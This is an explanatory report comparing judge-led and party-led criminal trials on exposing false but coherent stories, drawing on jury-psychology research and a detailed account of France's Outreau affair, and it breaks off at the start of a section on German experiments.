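# Judge-led and party-led trials: which catches a false but convincing story?

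## What narrative error is, and two ways of running a trial

Criminal courts in the Western tradition follow two broad models. In the inquisitorial model, traditional in continental Europe, a judge or other official gathers the evidence and questions the witnesses. In the adversarial model, traditional in England, the United States and other common-law countries, two opposing parties gather the evidence and present it to a mostly passive judge or jury. Lawyers have argued for well over a century about which is better at finding the truth.

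Part of that argument concerns false stories. A court sees only the evidence a crime leaves behind, and a false account can fit all of it. The question is whether an official who can look wherever he or she thinks fit is better placed to expose such an account than an opponent who has a reason to look for its weak point. This became a public question in France after the Outreau affair, in which an investigating judge built a case on false accusations of child sexual abuse and innocent people went to prison.

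### A false story that fits

Narrative error is a wrong finding of fact that a court makes because a false story was coherent and seemed to explain the evidence. The nearest term in the legal literature is "narrative fallacy". *The narrative fallacy* (2006), an article on evidence law, uses it to mean a faulty rule of thumb in which fact-finders use narratives to make sense of insufficient information, choose the wrong narrative, and distort the evidence.

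*Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (Griffin, 2013) examines a Wisconsin murder trial in which key evidence fit two opposing stories. Julie Jensen died in 1998 after swallowing ethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. Ten days earlier she had given a neighbour a sealed letter for the police, naming her husband Mark as the first suspect if anything should happen to her. Investigators found searches about poisoning on the family computer and e-mails showing that Mark was having an affair. The prosecution said that he had killed her. The defence said that Julie, depressed and in despair over the affair, had killed herself and framed him in revenge. The letter fits both accounts, and so does the affair, which could be a motive for murder or for suicide. The jurors interpreted the letter as the prosecution did and convicted him; one of them called it a "clear road map". Griffin worries that, in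 reaching this verdict, they may have overlooked how inconclusive some of the evidence was because one story dominated. Nobody has shown that the verdict was wrong, and a second jury, which did not see the letter, convicted Mark Jensen again in 2023.

Courts also go wrong in other ways. If a police officer plants blood on a sock, a jury that reasons perfectly from this fabricated evidence will still reach a false conclusion. A court may also make a legal error. In the Jensen trial, an appeal court accepted that the judge may have been wrong to admit the letter, but that would be a mistake about what a jury may hear, and it leaves open how Julie Jensen died. Or a single piece of evidence may be mistaken, as when an honest eyewitness picks the wrong person out of a line-up. In narrative error, by contrast, the fact-finder misinterprets the evidence, reading ambiguous items in the light of the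 story and explaining away those that do not fit.

These categories overlap in practice. A mistaken identification or a lie can start a false story, and investigators may then take a suspect's nervousness in an interview or a weak alibi as confirmation. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* describes how a defendant may not be acquitted even when DNA from the crime scene does not match theirs, if the prosecutor has a good story to explain the mismatch.

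### How fact-finders build a story

The best-known account of the mental process is the story model of the American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) explains that evidence reaches jurors out of order and with gaps, and that the meaning of each piece depends on other pieces. Jurors cope by building a story, a sequence of events connected by human motives and goals. They draw on the testimony, their knowledge of similar events, and their sense of what a complete story contains. Once the judge has told them the possible verdicts, they pick the one that best fits the story, so the verdict rests only indirectly on the evidence.

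On this model, jurors accept a story according to its coverage and its coherence. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence consists of consistency (the story contradicts neither itself nor evidence the juror believes), plausibility (it matches what the juror knows about how the world works) and completeness (it has all its expected parts, including a motive). Confidence also depends on uniqueness, because belief in a story falls if a second coherent one is available. A false story can satisfy all these principles, and a true one can fail them because real events include coincidences and things nobody saw. A false story may also seem unique because nobody has produced a second one.

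To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, played a recording to 130 students acting as jurors. It contained 100 sentences of evidence from a real murder trial, fifty for the prosecution and fifty for the defence. Every student heard the same sentences, with the prosecution's first, but the experimenters arranged each side's fifty either in the order the events had happened ("story order") or in the order the witnesses had testified ("witness order").

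| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Students who chose guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The gap between the extremes is 47 percentage points, on identical evidence. The students heard a short summary and filled in a questionnaire alone, so we cannot infer from the experiment how large the effect would be after a long trial and a jury's deliberation. But the result makes it hard to maintain that jurors simply add up the evidence. An earlier memory test by Pennington and Hastie suggests why a story, once accepted, is difficult to dislodge. Their subjects filled gaps in the story behind their own verdict and remembered these additions as testimony. They were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to that story, including sentences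 that nobody had presented to them.

The obvious remedy for a false story is a rival story, but a weak rival may not help. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reports conviction rates of 48 to 54 per cent when the defence offered a weak story and 42 to 45 per cent when it offered none. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but it gives no sign that the weak story helped.

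In the Netherlands the psychologists Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag turned this research into a criticism of the courts. In their theory of anchored narratives, summarised in Verheij and Bex's *Accepting the Truth of a Story about the Facts*, a court judges first whether the story is a good one and then whether the evidence ties it to the world. The ties are common-sense rules, called anchors, that people usually leave unspoken. A policeman's statement that he saw Peter fire at George is proof only to someone who accepts that policemen generally tell the truth. Anchors have exceptions, so a careful court also asks whether this policeman had a reason to lie. Legal systems may even rely on opposite anchors. English law allows a conviction on a confession alone, while Dutch law requires further evidence, which suggests that the English believe confessions are usually true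 and the Dutch have doubts.

The three psychologists tested the theory on thirty-five "dubious" convictions. They counted a conviction as dubious if an appeal court had reversed it on a different view of the evidence, or if the defence lawyer still firmly believed the client was innocent. Criminal lawyers supplied some of the cases, and others came from trials in which one of the three had been an expert witness. Cases chosen this way can show how a court comes to accept a good story with poor anchoring, but not how often that happens, and a lawyer's belief is weak evidence that the client was innocent. According to Verheij and Bex, evidence theorists also complained that the theory used its central terms loosely and did not clearly separate how courts reason from how they should reason.

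Van Koppen has since developed the theory with the legal philosopher Anne Ruth Mackor. In *The Scenario Theory about Evidence in Criminal Law*, Mackor and van Koppen (2021) respond to the common objection that emphasising coherence favours a coherent false story over a less coherent true one. They argue that a story must also agree with the evidence and with general knowledge, and that fact-finders must make serious attempts to prove it false. Requiring such agreement helps little against the kind of error at issue here, since the false story already agrees with the evidence the court has, but trying to prove the story false is more promising.

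To break such a story, someone needs what Mackor and van Koppen call a discriminating fact, one that a rival account explains better or worse. Suppose a witness saw the defendant near the scene of the crime. If the defendant says that he was at home, the sighting counts against him. If he says that he was visiting a friend who lives nearby, it counts for little, because both accounts lead one to expect it. Writing E for the sighting and H for each hypothesis, the two situations are:

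P(E | H_crime) : P(E | H_home) > 1

P(E | H_crime) : P(E | H_friend) = 1

If a false story and the true one explain every known item of evidence equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 for each item, and rereading the evidence will not show which story is true. (Many adherents of the scenario theory accept this translation into probabilities but think it loses something, because people judge a scenario as a whole.) Somebody has to think of the rival account, work out where the two would differ, and look for evidence there. Judge-led and party-led trials give this work to different people.

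### One witness under each procedure

In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška described the two modes of trial by what happens to a witness in each. For example, the witness might be a neighbour who saw a car outside a house on the night of a killing.

Under inquisitorial procedure, a witness belongs to the court rather than to either side. The lawyers are not supposed to prepare her testimony, and in some countries coaching her would come close to a crime. The judge already has a case file summarising what she is likely to say, because he needs some idea of the case to question her usefully. He first invites her to tell what she knows in her own words, and interrupts only to help her, clear up a point or bring her back to the subject. Then he asks his own questions, some of which test her reliability. The prosecution and the defence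 may ask theirs afterwards, but the judge has usually obtained most of her evidence already.

Under adversarial procedure, the side that expects to gain from a witness's testimony calls her. Its lawyer has often gone through her account with her beforehand, and questions her first, keeping the questions fairly narrow. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines her, either to cast doubt on her testimony or to draw out something that helps the opposing side. The judge or jury listens. A judge may step in to clarify an answer, but he knows almost nothing about the case in advance, and an appeal court may overturn the verdict if he intervenes too much.

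Damaška saw different dangers in each arrangement. The judge who has read the file forms a tentative theory, which shapes his questions and may make him more receptive to answers that agree with it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and believe what fits a hypothesis one already holds. The passive listener can suspend judgement for longer, but may never hear a fact that neither party wants to raise. The neighbour, after an hour with a partisan lawyer, may fill gaps in her memory with what the lawyer seems to expect and later mistake the additions for memories. Cross-examination can expose a mistaken witness, but it can just as easily make a reliable one look doubtful. Damaška declined to say which set of dangers was worse, and noted that much of the received wisdom on the subject was intuition, even among psychologists.

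### Three choices that the labels run together

The neighbour's trial combines three choices that a legal system could make separately: who gathers the evidence before trial, who questions the witnesses at trial, and whether the person who decides the case has read the case file.

Damaška thought the first had far larger consequences than the style of questioning. In the adversarial system, each side searches for evidence that supports its own case and is often reluctant to share what it finds. In the inquisitorial system, a state agency has the main duty to search, and it generally passes everything it finds to the court. Damaška guessed that the inquisitorial court ends up with somewhat more information, though it may be less reliable. This matters for narrative error because if nobody looked before trial for the fact that would distinguish the true story from the false one, even the best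 cross-examiner will probably not know to ask about it.

Countries mix these choices. In Damaška's account, the parties examined the witnesses in Spain and Scandinavia, both outside the common-law world. Germany's code had allowed cross-examination by the parties since 1877, but its courts did not use it. A Croatian court tried it in the 1960s with little preparation, and Damaška calls the result a fiasco. The third choice can also be adjusted. Some continental reformers wanted to leave the judge with a file, but one too short to support a final opinion.

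The boundary is even blurrier in civil cases. Cavallini and Cirillo point out in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems* that the parties, not the judge, introduce the facts in continental civil suits, while American judges have taken on a growing role in managing cases. *Toward an Account of the Nineteenth-Century Emergence of the Comparative Accusatorial/Inquisitorial Divide* reports that scholars still disagree about how to define the two labels and whether to keep them. The labels remain convenient for describing whole traditions, but evidence that one "system" outperforms the other is hard to use without knowing which of the three choices differed.

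### The French offices and stages

France has a mixed system, in which an official investigates serious crimes in writing and largely in private, and a court then tries them orally and normally in public. An exercise for law students by Nicolas-Gréciano, in *Procédure pénale*, shows how a case opens. Manon complains to a police officer that her husband, Vincent, has been sexually violent towards her. The prosecutor learns of the complaint and formally requests an investigation of Vincent for rape. The investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) summons Vincent and his lawyer to a first interview and, on the basis of Manon's statements, places him under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). The students have to say whether the investigation opened properly and whether Vincent's new status is the right one.

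From then on the investigating judge directs the inquiry. The judge must look for evidence both for and against the accused, and can hear witnesses, order searches, appoint experts and bring the accuser and the accused face to face. The judge does not sit at the trial. Investigating judges handle few French criminal cases (about 4 per cent by 2010), but the law requires one for the most serious offences. Everything they collect goes into the case file, or *dossier*.

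Other magistrates can check the investigation. Since a reform in 2000, a separate judge, the liberty and custody judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*), has decided whether a suspect waits for trial in prison; before that, the investigating judge could order it. The investigation chamber, a panel of the regional court of appeal, hears appeals against both judges' decisions. The investigating judge eventually either drops the case or sends it to trial, and the accused can appeal to the same chamber against being sent to trial. All of these people work from the same case file.

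The assize court (*cour d'assises*) tries the most serious crimes. Three judges sit with six jurors at first instance (Ministère de la Justice, 2024) and with nine on appeal. Until 2012 there were nine jurors at first instance and twelve on appeal. The presiding judge, who has studied the file, sets out the charges, tells the accused of the right to silence, and questions him or her before the court hears any witness, expert or victim. The jurors have not read the file and judge by what they hear. The order is much the same in the ministry's 2026 leaflet, and only the assize court draws jurors, since France now also has a criminal court of professional judges for some serious crimes (Ministère de la Justice, 2026).

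The law of 15 June 2000 also introduced an appeal against assize verdicts. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the criminal chamber of the Court of Cassation (the country's highest criminal court) designates a different assize court to hold a new trial.

The presiding judge's dominance is still disputed. In a written question, *Réforme de la cour d'assises et redéfinition du rôle de son président*, the deputy Florence Joubert asked the justice minister to consider redefining the role so that the hearing centres on the parties, as an official committee recommended in 2009. Parliament is also still revising the rules. According to the legal publisher Lefebvre Dalloz (2026), some provisions of a law of 23 July 2026 will take effect by 1 January 2027.

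### False convictions and total errors

Judging whether one procedure is better at catching false stories requires defining "better". A false conviction is the conviction of a person who did not commit the crime. The total of wrong outcomes also includes wrongful acquittals, some of which are narrative errors too, such as when a jury believes a well-made false alibi. Damaška, criticising an early laboratory comparison of the two modes of trial, insisted that reducing false convictions and reducing the total of wrong outcomes are different aims.

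Suppose 1,000 people stand trial, 900 of them guilty and 100 innocent. One procedure convicts 10 of the innocent and acquits 90 of the guilty, for a total of 100 errors. Another convicts only 5 of the innocent but acquits 150 of the guilty, for a total of 155. The second procedure halves the false convictions but makes more mistakes overall. Many people would still prefer it because punishing an innocent person is much the worse wrong, but that is a judgement about values, not about skill at finding facts. A court can cut false convictions simply by becoming more reluctant to convict anyone, so a fall in false convictions doesn't by itself show that the court has become better at detecting false stories. If it had, it ought to convict fewer innocent people without acquitting more guilty ones.

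This report therefore compares the procedures mainly by their false convictions, and uses total errors to check how each procedure achieved its result. That check is seldom possible outside the laboratory, because wrongful acquittals mostly stay hidden, even though exonerations reveal some false convictions. For most verdicts, as Damaška observed, researchers have no independent record of what happened. He proposed filming a staged crime, showing the film to witnesses, and checking the findings of each kind of trial against it.

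## Why other judges did not stop the Outreau case, and what the trials did

Under French law, a prosecutor, a custody judge and a panel of appeal judges could each check the work of Fabrice Burgaud, the investigating judge in the Outreau affair, and the defence could ask for further inquiries. None of these checks stopped the accusations, which came chiefly from Myriam Badaoui. She, her husband Thierry Delay and a neighbouring couple, David Delplanque and Aurélie Grenon, had abused children. She then accused many other people, who had not, of belonging to an abuse ring that extended to Belgium. After the last acquittals, a parliamentary commission heard 221 people, obtained the whole case file and examined each check. Its report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006), is the main evidence on why the checks failed.

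### What a second reader of the same file adds

A second opinion is most useful when it can be wrong for different reasons from the first. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if each member of a panel is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) object that when people judge a case from one shared body of evidence, their errors are not independent, because misleading evidence misleads all of them. As such a panel grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

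Suppose that a reviewer lets a false accusation through 30 per cent of the time. If three reviewers err independently, all three will miss it in 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of cases. Now suppose instead that in 20 per cent of cases the file would mislead any careful reader, and that in the rest each reviewer misses the error 12.5 per cent of the time. One reviewer still fails 30 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But the chance that all three fail is now

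0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

and a hundred more reviewers would not bring it below that.

The Outreau file did contain reasons for doubt. In March 2002, after speaking to a French colleague, Belgian police officers wrote a note, later added to the file, that Badaoui said yes to everything investigators suggested and that nobody could rely on her statements. But the magistrates who reviewed the case were less independent than the people in Dietrich and List's model, who make up their own minds about the shared evidence, because the magistrates also read one another's decisions.

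### The prosecutor

Gérald Lesigne, the chief prosecutor at Boulogne-sur-Mer, took over the case from his deputy in June 2001. According to the Assemblée nationale, he agreed every time Burgaud asked to widen the investigation, never requested additional inquiries, and never appealed against any of Burgaud's orders during the investigation. That same month he told his superiors it was "established" that the adults were making money from child pornography, through a shop in Boulogne and similar businesses in Belgium. The file never contained any evidence of this. Burgaud's clerk told members of the Assemblée that the judge lacked the confidence to stand up to such a forceful prosecutor. Lesigne denied having dictated anything.

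He did have doubts. He said that from 2002 the children were "recognising" an abuser in almost anyone they met, in a supermarket or at a police station. He discussed this with Burgaud, and they decided not to charge some of the people the children had named. The case against those already charged went on, although much of it came from the same children.

A rumour about a beard shows how evidence became more incriminating as it passed between offices. In June 2001 a social worker told the police that, according to local talk, Alain Marécaux, a bailiff whom Badaoui had accused, had shaved off his goatee and moustache. Detectives asked his barber, who said that the beard rounded his face but that anyone who knew him would easily recognise him. Lesigne's final submissions turned this into testimony that Marécaux had substantially altered his appearance, and listed it among the signs of guilt.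 The investigating judge's order sending Marécaux to trial contained the same passage.

By then the judge was Cyril Lacombe, who had replaced Burgaud in September 2002. Lacombe, not the prosecutor, had to decide who should stand trial. Lesigne signed his submissions on 6 March 2003, and Lacombe signed a 93-page order a week later. The two texts were nearly identical. Lacombe's order even repeated a typing error by Lesigne, which turned a suspect's "will to dominate" into a "will to nominate". Both documents accused Franck Lavier of raping several children between September 1998 and May 2000, including a son who was not born until August 2000. The appeal judges removed that charge. Lacombe told the deputies that he had reproduced an analysis he agreed with, and rejected the word "copy-paste". The judge who later presided over the Paris appeal trial estimated that investigating judges copy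 the prosecutor's text in 95 per cent of cases.

Lesigne and Lacombe did disagree about one defendant, Odile Marécaux, the bailiff's wife. Lesigne wanted to drop the sexual charges against her, but Lacombe refused. When Lesigne appealed, his superiors at Douai argued for sending her to trial on more counts than Lacombe had ordered.

### Detention and appeal

The two liberty and custody judges who handled the case held a new office. They granted Burgaud's requests to imprison twelve of the thirteen people whom the courts later acquitted, all but Karine Duchochois, and every request to extend a detention. Nationally, liberty and custody judges approved 92 per cent of requests in 2001 and about 90 per cent in 2004. Jocelyne Rubantel, one of the two judges in the case, pointed out that a high rate may just mean that investigating judges ask when they have good grounds. The Assemblée nationale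 accepted that the percentages alone prove little.

The judges' descriptions of their working conditions are more revealing. They also dealt with detained migrants from the Sangatte camp and with fast-track trials, and often received the Outreau suspects late at night. Maurice Marlière, who took most of the decisions, sometimes got home at one or two in the morning. He believed that the law forbade him to discuss the facts with the suspect, although the code told him to decide in light of the file. The written record of each hearing was four or five lines of standard wording. When a prisoner later applied for release, the judge decided on paper without seeing the prisoner, and Rubantel first saw the faces of the accused on television.

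Two decisions went against detention, both after someone had given the judge an argument against it. A deputy prosecutor had opposed detention in Duchochois's case, and Marlière released Christian Godard after reading a brief of some twenty pages from his lawyer. Such arguments did not always succeed. The Marécaux couple's lawyers filed long briefs almost every time, and their clients still spent months in prison.

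The investigation chamber at Douai reviewed these judges' decisions. Its president and four other judges, one of them part-time, issued more than 2,600 rulings a year. A judge had at most two or three days to read about eight files and report on them to colleagues. For the couple's first appeal, the president, Didier Beauvais, had the file for about 48 hours, and he and the defence lawyer passed its volumes back and forth in a shared office. The Assemblée nationale counted 67 detention rulings on seven of the people in the case, 60 of which upheld the lower judge's decision.

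In several rulings the chamber cited a prisoner's "view of the facts", meaning his or her insistence on innocence, as a reason to refuse release. Guilty and innocent people would usually both deny a charge, so a denial should have counted for little either way. The rulings also depended on more than the evidence. The chamber refused to release Roselyne Godard in April 2002, then released her four months later when different judges were sitting.

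### What the defence asked for

If the people who review a file cannot tell whether its story is true, somebody has to add evidence to the file, and the defence tried to do so. In the summer of 2002, Alain Marécaux's lawyer asked for several inquiries that might have produced what Mackor and van Koppen call discriminating facts. He wanted the children to look at photographs of everyone whom witnesses had accused in detail, and at pictures of Marécaux from the time of the alleged crimes. He asked the judge to question the French detective who had followed the trail in Belgium. He also wanted his client's work diaries, which could have settled whether Marécaux had dealt with Badaoui and her husband as a bailiff in 1998, as she said, or in 1995 or 1996, as he said.

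Lacombe formally took over on 3 September 2002 and refused all of it the next day. He reasoned that since nobody had seized the diaries at the office, Marécaux had in all likelihood destroyed them or thrown them away, so a new search was unnecessary. He also refused to let Sandrine Lavier, another of the accused, face her three adult accusers one at a time. Burgaud had made her face all three together, and her lawyer had complained that Delplanque and Grenon simply went along with what Badaoui said. Lacombe answered that Burgaud had already ruled on a similar request and that nothing new had happened since.

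Psychological evidence mattered a great deal because there was no physical proof, but the defence had no more success in challenging it. The Assemblée nationale found that the investigating judge, Burgaud, had refused every request for a second opinion on a psychiatric or psychological report, and that every appeal against these refusals had failed. Burgaud chose the experts and then ruled on whether their work was good enough. He gave the defence ten days to object to a report, but sometimes withheld the report for much longer. For example, a psychologist delivered an assessment of Badaoui in April 2001, and the parties learned of it in March 2002. When the psychiatrists' report on Sandrine Lavier contradicted the psychologist's, her lawyer asked for a new examination. Burgaud replied that the ten days for challenging the psychologist's report had run out, although they had ended before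 the lawyer could have seen the contradiction.

Beauvais could also stop an appeal against such a refusal from reaching his colleagues. He stopped six of about ten, three because the request was inadmissible and three on its merits.

The defence was also uneven. François Mourmand went before the investigation chamber eight times without a lawyer. He died in prison in June 2002, after fourteen months in custody, and never stood trial.

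### Judges who follow judges

The Assemblée nationale called the common problem *suivisme judiciaire* (roughly "judicial following"), the temptation to confirm the previous magistrate's decision out of intellectual comfort or lack of time. One member of the investigation chamber said she saw no reason to go further if a colleague had given reasons and she agreed with him after checking the parts of the file he cited. That way, she would have read the passages that supported the decision without looking for those that undermined it. Guy Canivet, then France's most senior judge, told the deputies that so many people took part in each decision that nobody was really responsible for it, which he called judicial bureaucracy.

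Burgaud also removed evidence from the file that could have raised doubts about the case. In January 2002 one of the accused, the younger Daniel Legrand, had invented the murder of a small girl, partly to show that Badaoui would confirm anything. She confirmed it, but the police searched for a body and found none, and Legrand admitted the invention. That April, Burgaud moved the murder into a separate case, so the lawyers lost access to their best evidence that Badaoui made things up. Several of them believed he did it to save the prosecution. The deputies suspected at least that he wanted to finish before he left for a new post.

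Journalists who did not depend on the case file found out more. That same month, the television channel France 3 broadcast its own inquiry into Legrand's father, a metalworker whom Badaoui had accused of running a sex shop in Ostend and taking part in abuse in Belgium. Witnesses told the reporters that he had neither the time nor the money for trips to Belgium. The reporters also found that the Ostend trade register did not list him as a shop owner, but he stayed in prison for two more years.

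*Suivisme* also seems to occur outside inquisitorial procedure. Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage, a professor of law, told the deputies that judges who supervise investigations in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom also almost always approve what the police or prosecutors ask for. They tend to check whether a request is legal and not whether it is wise, and they trust people who know the case better than they do.

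### Saint-Omer, 2004

The trial opened at Saint-Omer on 4 May 2004. For the first time, the accusers had to repeat their story in open court, with all the defence lawyers present and free to question them. Florence Aubenas, who covered the trial for *Libération*, described to the deputies how the story failed. The accused sat stiffly and avoided contact with one another, because each believed the abuse ring was real and thought he or she was the only innocent person among them. One by one, they stood up and said they had done nothing. Thierry Delay, who had denied everything until then, admitted his guilt. When the lawyers asked how many people had taken part, he answered "four and only four". Each lawyer then asked whether his or her client had been there, and each time Delay said no.

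Badaoui then pointed at the thirteen others in turn and said that they had not been there either. By 27 May the court had released everyone still in custody who denied the charges. The children testified behind closed doors, and Aubenas thought their evidence further weakened the prosecution's case.

On 2 July 2004 the assize court acquitted seven of the seventeen defendants and convicted ten. Four of the ten were the real abusers. The other six were innocent, and the main accuser had cleared them in front of the court. This verdict is hard to reconcile with the Assemblée nationale's statement that the court had "perfectly" fulfilled its role, thanks to its oral hearing with both sides taking part.

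Nobody can say for certain why, because French assize courts did not yet have to give written reasons and the judges and jurors must keep their deliberations secret. Several things may have contributed. Badaoui later went back on her retraction, so the jurors had to decide which of her versions to believe. They also had accusations from children, some of whom really were victims, and psychologists who had vouched for them. And they did not hear from François-Xavier Masson, the police commissioner who had led the investigation. Masson had concluded in July 2002 that his officers could not confirm any organised network, and that the truth was probably "much simpler and much more sordid". The chief prosecutor at Douai wrote to the justice ministry that the prosecution had not called him because his conclusions were so cautious. When defence lawyers raised the imaginary murder, they were told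 that the inquiry into it was still open.

After Badaoui retracted her accusations, weeks before the jury voted, newspapers wrote about thirteen innocent people whose lives the courts had ruined. Hostile press coverage is therefore a poor explanation for the six convictions.

### Paris, 2005

The six appealed, and an assize court in Paris retried them. The prosecutor was new to the case, whereas at Saint-Omer Lesigne had argued for accusations he had drawn up himself. The presiding judge called Masson to testify. On 18 November 2005 Badaoui said that the six had done nothing and that she had lied, and Delay supported her. Two children admitted that they too had lied, and the psychologists' evidence proved weak under questioning. The prosecutor asked the court to acquit everyone. The defence lawyers gave up their closing speeches and asked for a minute's silence for Mourmand. On 1 December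 the court acquitted all six.

| Defendants | Saint-Omer, July 2004 | Paris, December 2005 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Badaoui, Delay, Delplanque, Grenon) | Guilty | Did not appeal | Guilty |
| 6 | Guilty | Not guilty | Acquitted |
| 7 | Not guilty | Not tried again | Acquitted |

The courts acquitted thirteen people in the Outreau case, but had first convicted only six of them, not all thirteen as some accounts say. All thirteen except Duchochois had been in prison before trial, for almost twenty-six years in total. By this report's measure, the Saint-Omer court made six false convictions and acquitted none of the four abusers. The Paris court corrected all six false convictions. Too much had changed between the two trials to say which difference mattered most, and the Paris jurors must have known that the case was already a national scandal.

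### Disputes since the acquittals

The younger Daniel Legrand went on trial again in Rennes in 2015. A Paris court had acquitted him of crimes he allegedly committed as an adult, but only a juvenile court could try him for those alleged to have happened before he turned eighteen. The juvenile court also acquitted him. Burgaud testified there and again denied having done anything wrong.

Some of the children, now adults, are still convinced that guilty people went free. A 2012 documentary told the story from the side of some of the children, experts and magistrates. In 2023 one of the Delay sons called for a boycott of a television series that he said presented the adults as the main victims. His complaint is fair as a criticism of how France has remembered the case, because the courts recognised twelve children as victims and public sympathy largely moved to the acquitted adults. But it is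 not evidence against any of the thirteen who were acquitted, and no court has since found any of them guilty of these crimes.

Éric Maurel, then the prosecutor at Saint-Omer, told the justice ministry's inspectors that defence lawyers had deliberately harassed the child witnesses with questions as a strategy, despite the presiding judge's efforts to restore calm. He mentioned a child of about ten who had spent several hours in the witness box. If he is right, some of the questioning that helped to free innocent people also hurt children who had suffered real abuse. The Assemblée nationale put part of the blame on the investigation. Burgaud and the investigation chamber had refused to let the accused confront the children, which was understandable, but this only postponed the encounter to a courtroom, where the children were less protected.

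### One judge, the procedure, or the whole chain

The simplest explanation, that Burgaud was a poor investigator, does not explain why Lacombe refused the same kinds of request or why the appeal judges at Douai kept upholding the detentions. Burgaud handled the case in his first post, which he took up straight from judicial training school in September 2000. He told the deputies that nobody, including the prosecutor and the investigation chamber, had warned him he was on the wrong track. Those two had not, but Marlière had told him that his group confrontations were a mistake, two defence lawyers had visited him one evening to say the same, and Masson had warned him about arresting everyone the accusers named. In the spring of 2002 senior magistrates suggested bringing in a second investigating judge, but Burgaud preferred to carry on alone. In April 2009 the Conseil supérieur de la magistrature,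 which disciplines French judges, gave him a reprimand, its lightest penalty.

Other critics blame the office itself, because it requires one person both to look for the culprit and to weigh the evidence impartially. Thierry Marembert, a defence lawyer, made the most specific version of this argument to the deputies. He said that judges treat a prosecutor's argument in court with caution because they know they are hearing one side, but when they review an investigating judge's decision on appeal, they assume that someone has already examined both sides and look only for obvious mistakes. On this view, the investigating judge's official neutrality made the other judges less careful. This fits the record at Douai well, but one case cannot show that a different procedure would have done better. In California's McMartin preschool case, which followed adversarial procedure, people also spent years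 in custody on accusations of child abuse that never led to a conviction.

The Assemblée nationale blamed the failures on social workers, experts and the press as well as the judicial system, and concluded that no one man was solely responsible. The press affected the evidence, since some children repeated what they had seen on television. Its influence on the judges is less clear. Long after coverage had died down, judges went on citing the media storm in orders keeping people in prison, and journalists pointed out that nobody protested when the court released Grenon, who had confessed.

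Spreading the blame this widely is fair to Burgaud, but it can hide how closely the failures were connected. The prosecutor, the custody judges and the appeal judges all worked from a file that Burgaud had built, and he and then Lacombe decided whether the defence could add anything to it. One investigator's mistake could therefore go uncorrected at every later stage. Marembert's argument helps explain why so few of the people involved thought it was their job to look for mistakes.

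## Whether a neutral investigator stays neutral

Marembert thought that the other judges in the Outreau case dropped their guard because they took the investigating judge to be neutral. Their trust was not foolish, since neutrality is the main argument for letting a judge lead an inquiry. The argument has three premises:

1. The investigator has no stake in the outcome.
2. Someone without a stake looks as hard for evidence of innocence as for evidence of guilt.
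3. A search balanced in this way exposes a false story.

If all three are true, an investigating judge should catch more false stories than two parties who each look for what helps them. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. French law requires the judge to look for evidence on both sides, but that doesn't settle what a judge who sincerely tries to obey will do. Psychologists have been able to test this.

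### The stake a judge starts without

A judge gains nothing when a particular defendant goes to prison. Engel (2022) surveys the experiments on judges in *Judicial Decision-Making* and treats selfishness as at most a minor motive, relevant perhaps when a judge hopes for promotion or re-election. In one laboratory study he describes, people picked at random to decide for others took the job seriously and even spent some of their own allowance on it, although the result did not affect them.

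So the first premise is broadly true when an inquiry opens, but habit weakens it. Damaška quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that judges, being used to seeing criminals, are generally prejudiced against the accused. They would have this prejudice before they knew anything about the case. The judge's own decisions weaken the premise further. An official who has had someone locked up has something to lose if that person turns out to be innocent, as Burgaud did once he had asked for the Outreau detentions, and has more to lose with each further decision that would have to be reversed.

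### Why a judge needs a theory

The problem with the second premise is that, as Damaška pointed out, a judge has to know the case to question a witness well, and knowing it gives him a tentative theory that shapes his questions.

Suppose a neighbour saw a car outside the victim's house on the night of the killing. A judge who already suspects that the car was the defendant's will ask her about its colour, its make and the time. He is less likely to ask who else used to park there, though her answer might show that the story is false.

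Damaška thought that judges' awareness of this danger reduces but cannot remove it. Some continental lawyers familiar with Anglo-American trials called the questioning judge's position "psychologically unbearable".

The traditional continental answer, as Damaška reports it, is to compare the judge to a scientist. A scientist can form a tentative theory and still be impartial, and on this view so can a judge who knows the file. Only a personal stake or a closed mind would disqualify him. The comparison is fair, but it sets a demanding standard for the judge. Scientists have rivals who would enjoy refuting them, and they can usually repeat an experiment. An investigating judge working alone on one crime has neither advantage.

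Rassin (2020), in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, lists several possible reasons why a hypothesis would bias the search of someone who does not care who wins. The simplest is that people look for evidence of whatever they are asked about, and a criminal inquiry nearly always starts by asking whether the suspect is guilty, not whether he is innocent. Another is that people avoid information that would make them doubt a decision they have made. A third is that a judge who thinks freeing a dangerous criminal is the worst possible mistake may deliberately look harder for incriminating evidence.

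Something similar happens when people weigh evidence they already have. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe what psychologists call a coherence shift. As one interpretation starts to seem stronger, people give more weight to the items that support it and less to those that do not, so the evidence ends up looking more one-sided than it did at first. Advocates do this for the side they represent, but Engel points out that people who have to decide a case can also become partisan while believing they are impartial. The second premise does not account for this. Having no stake removes a motive for searching on one side, but the investigator still has a hypothesis, which can affect how they weigh the evidence.

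### Judges with and without the case file

Germany is a good place to test this because the judge who questions witnesses at trial has normally read the case file first. Bernd Schünemann, a professor of criminal law, ran a series of experiments on the subject at the University of Mannheim. Barton (1993) describes three of them in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, a lecture to defence lawyers on when to present their evidence.

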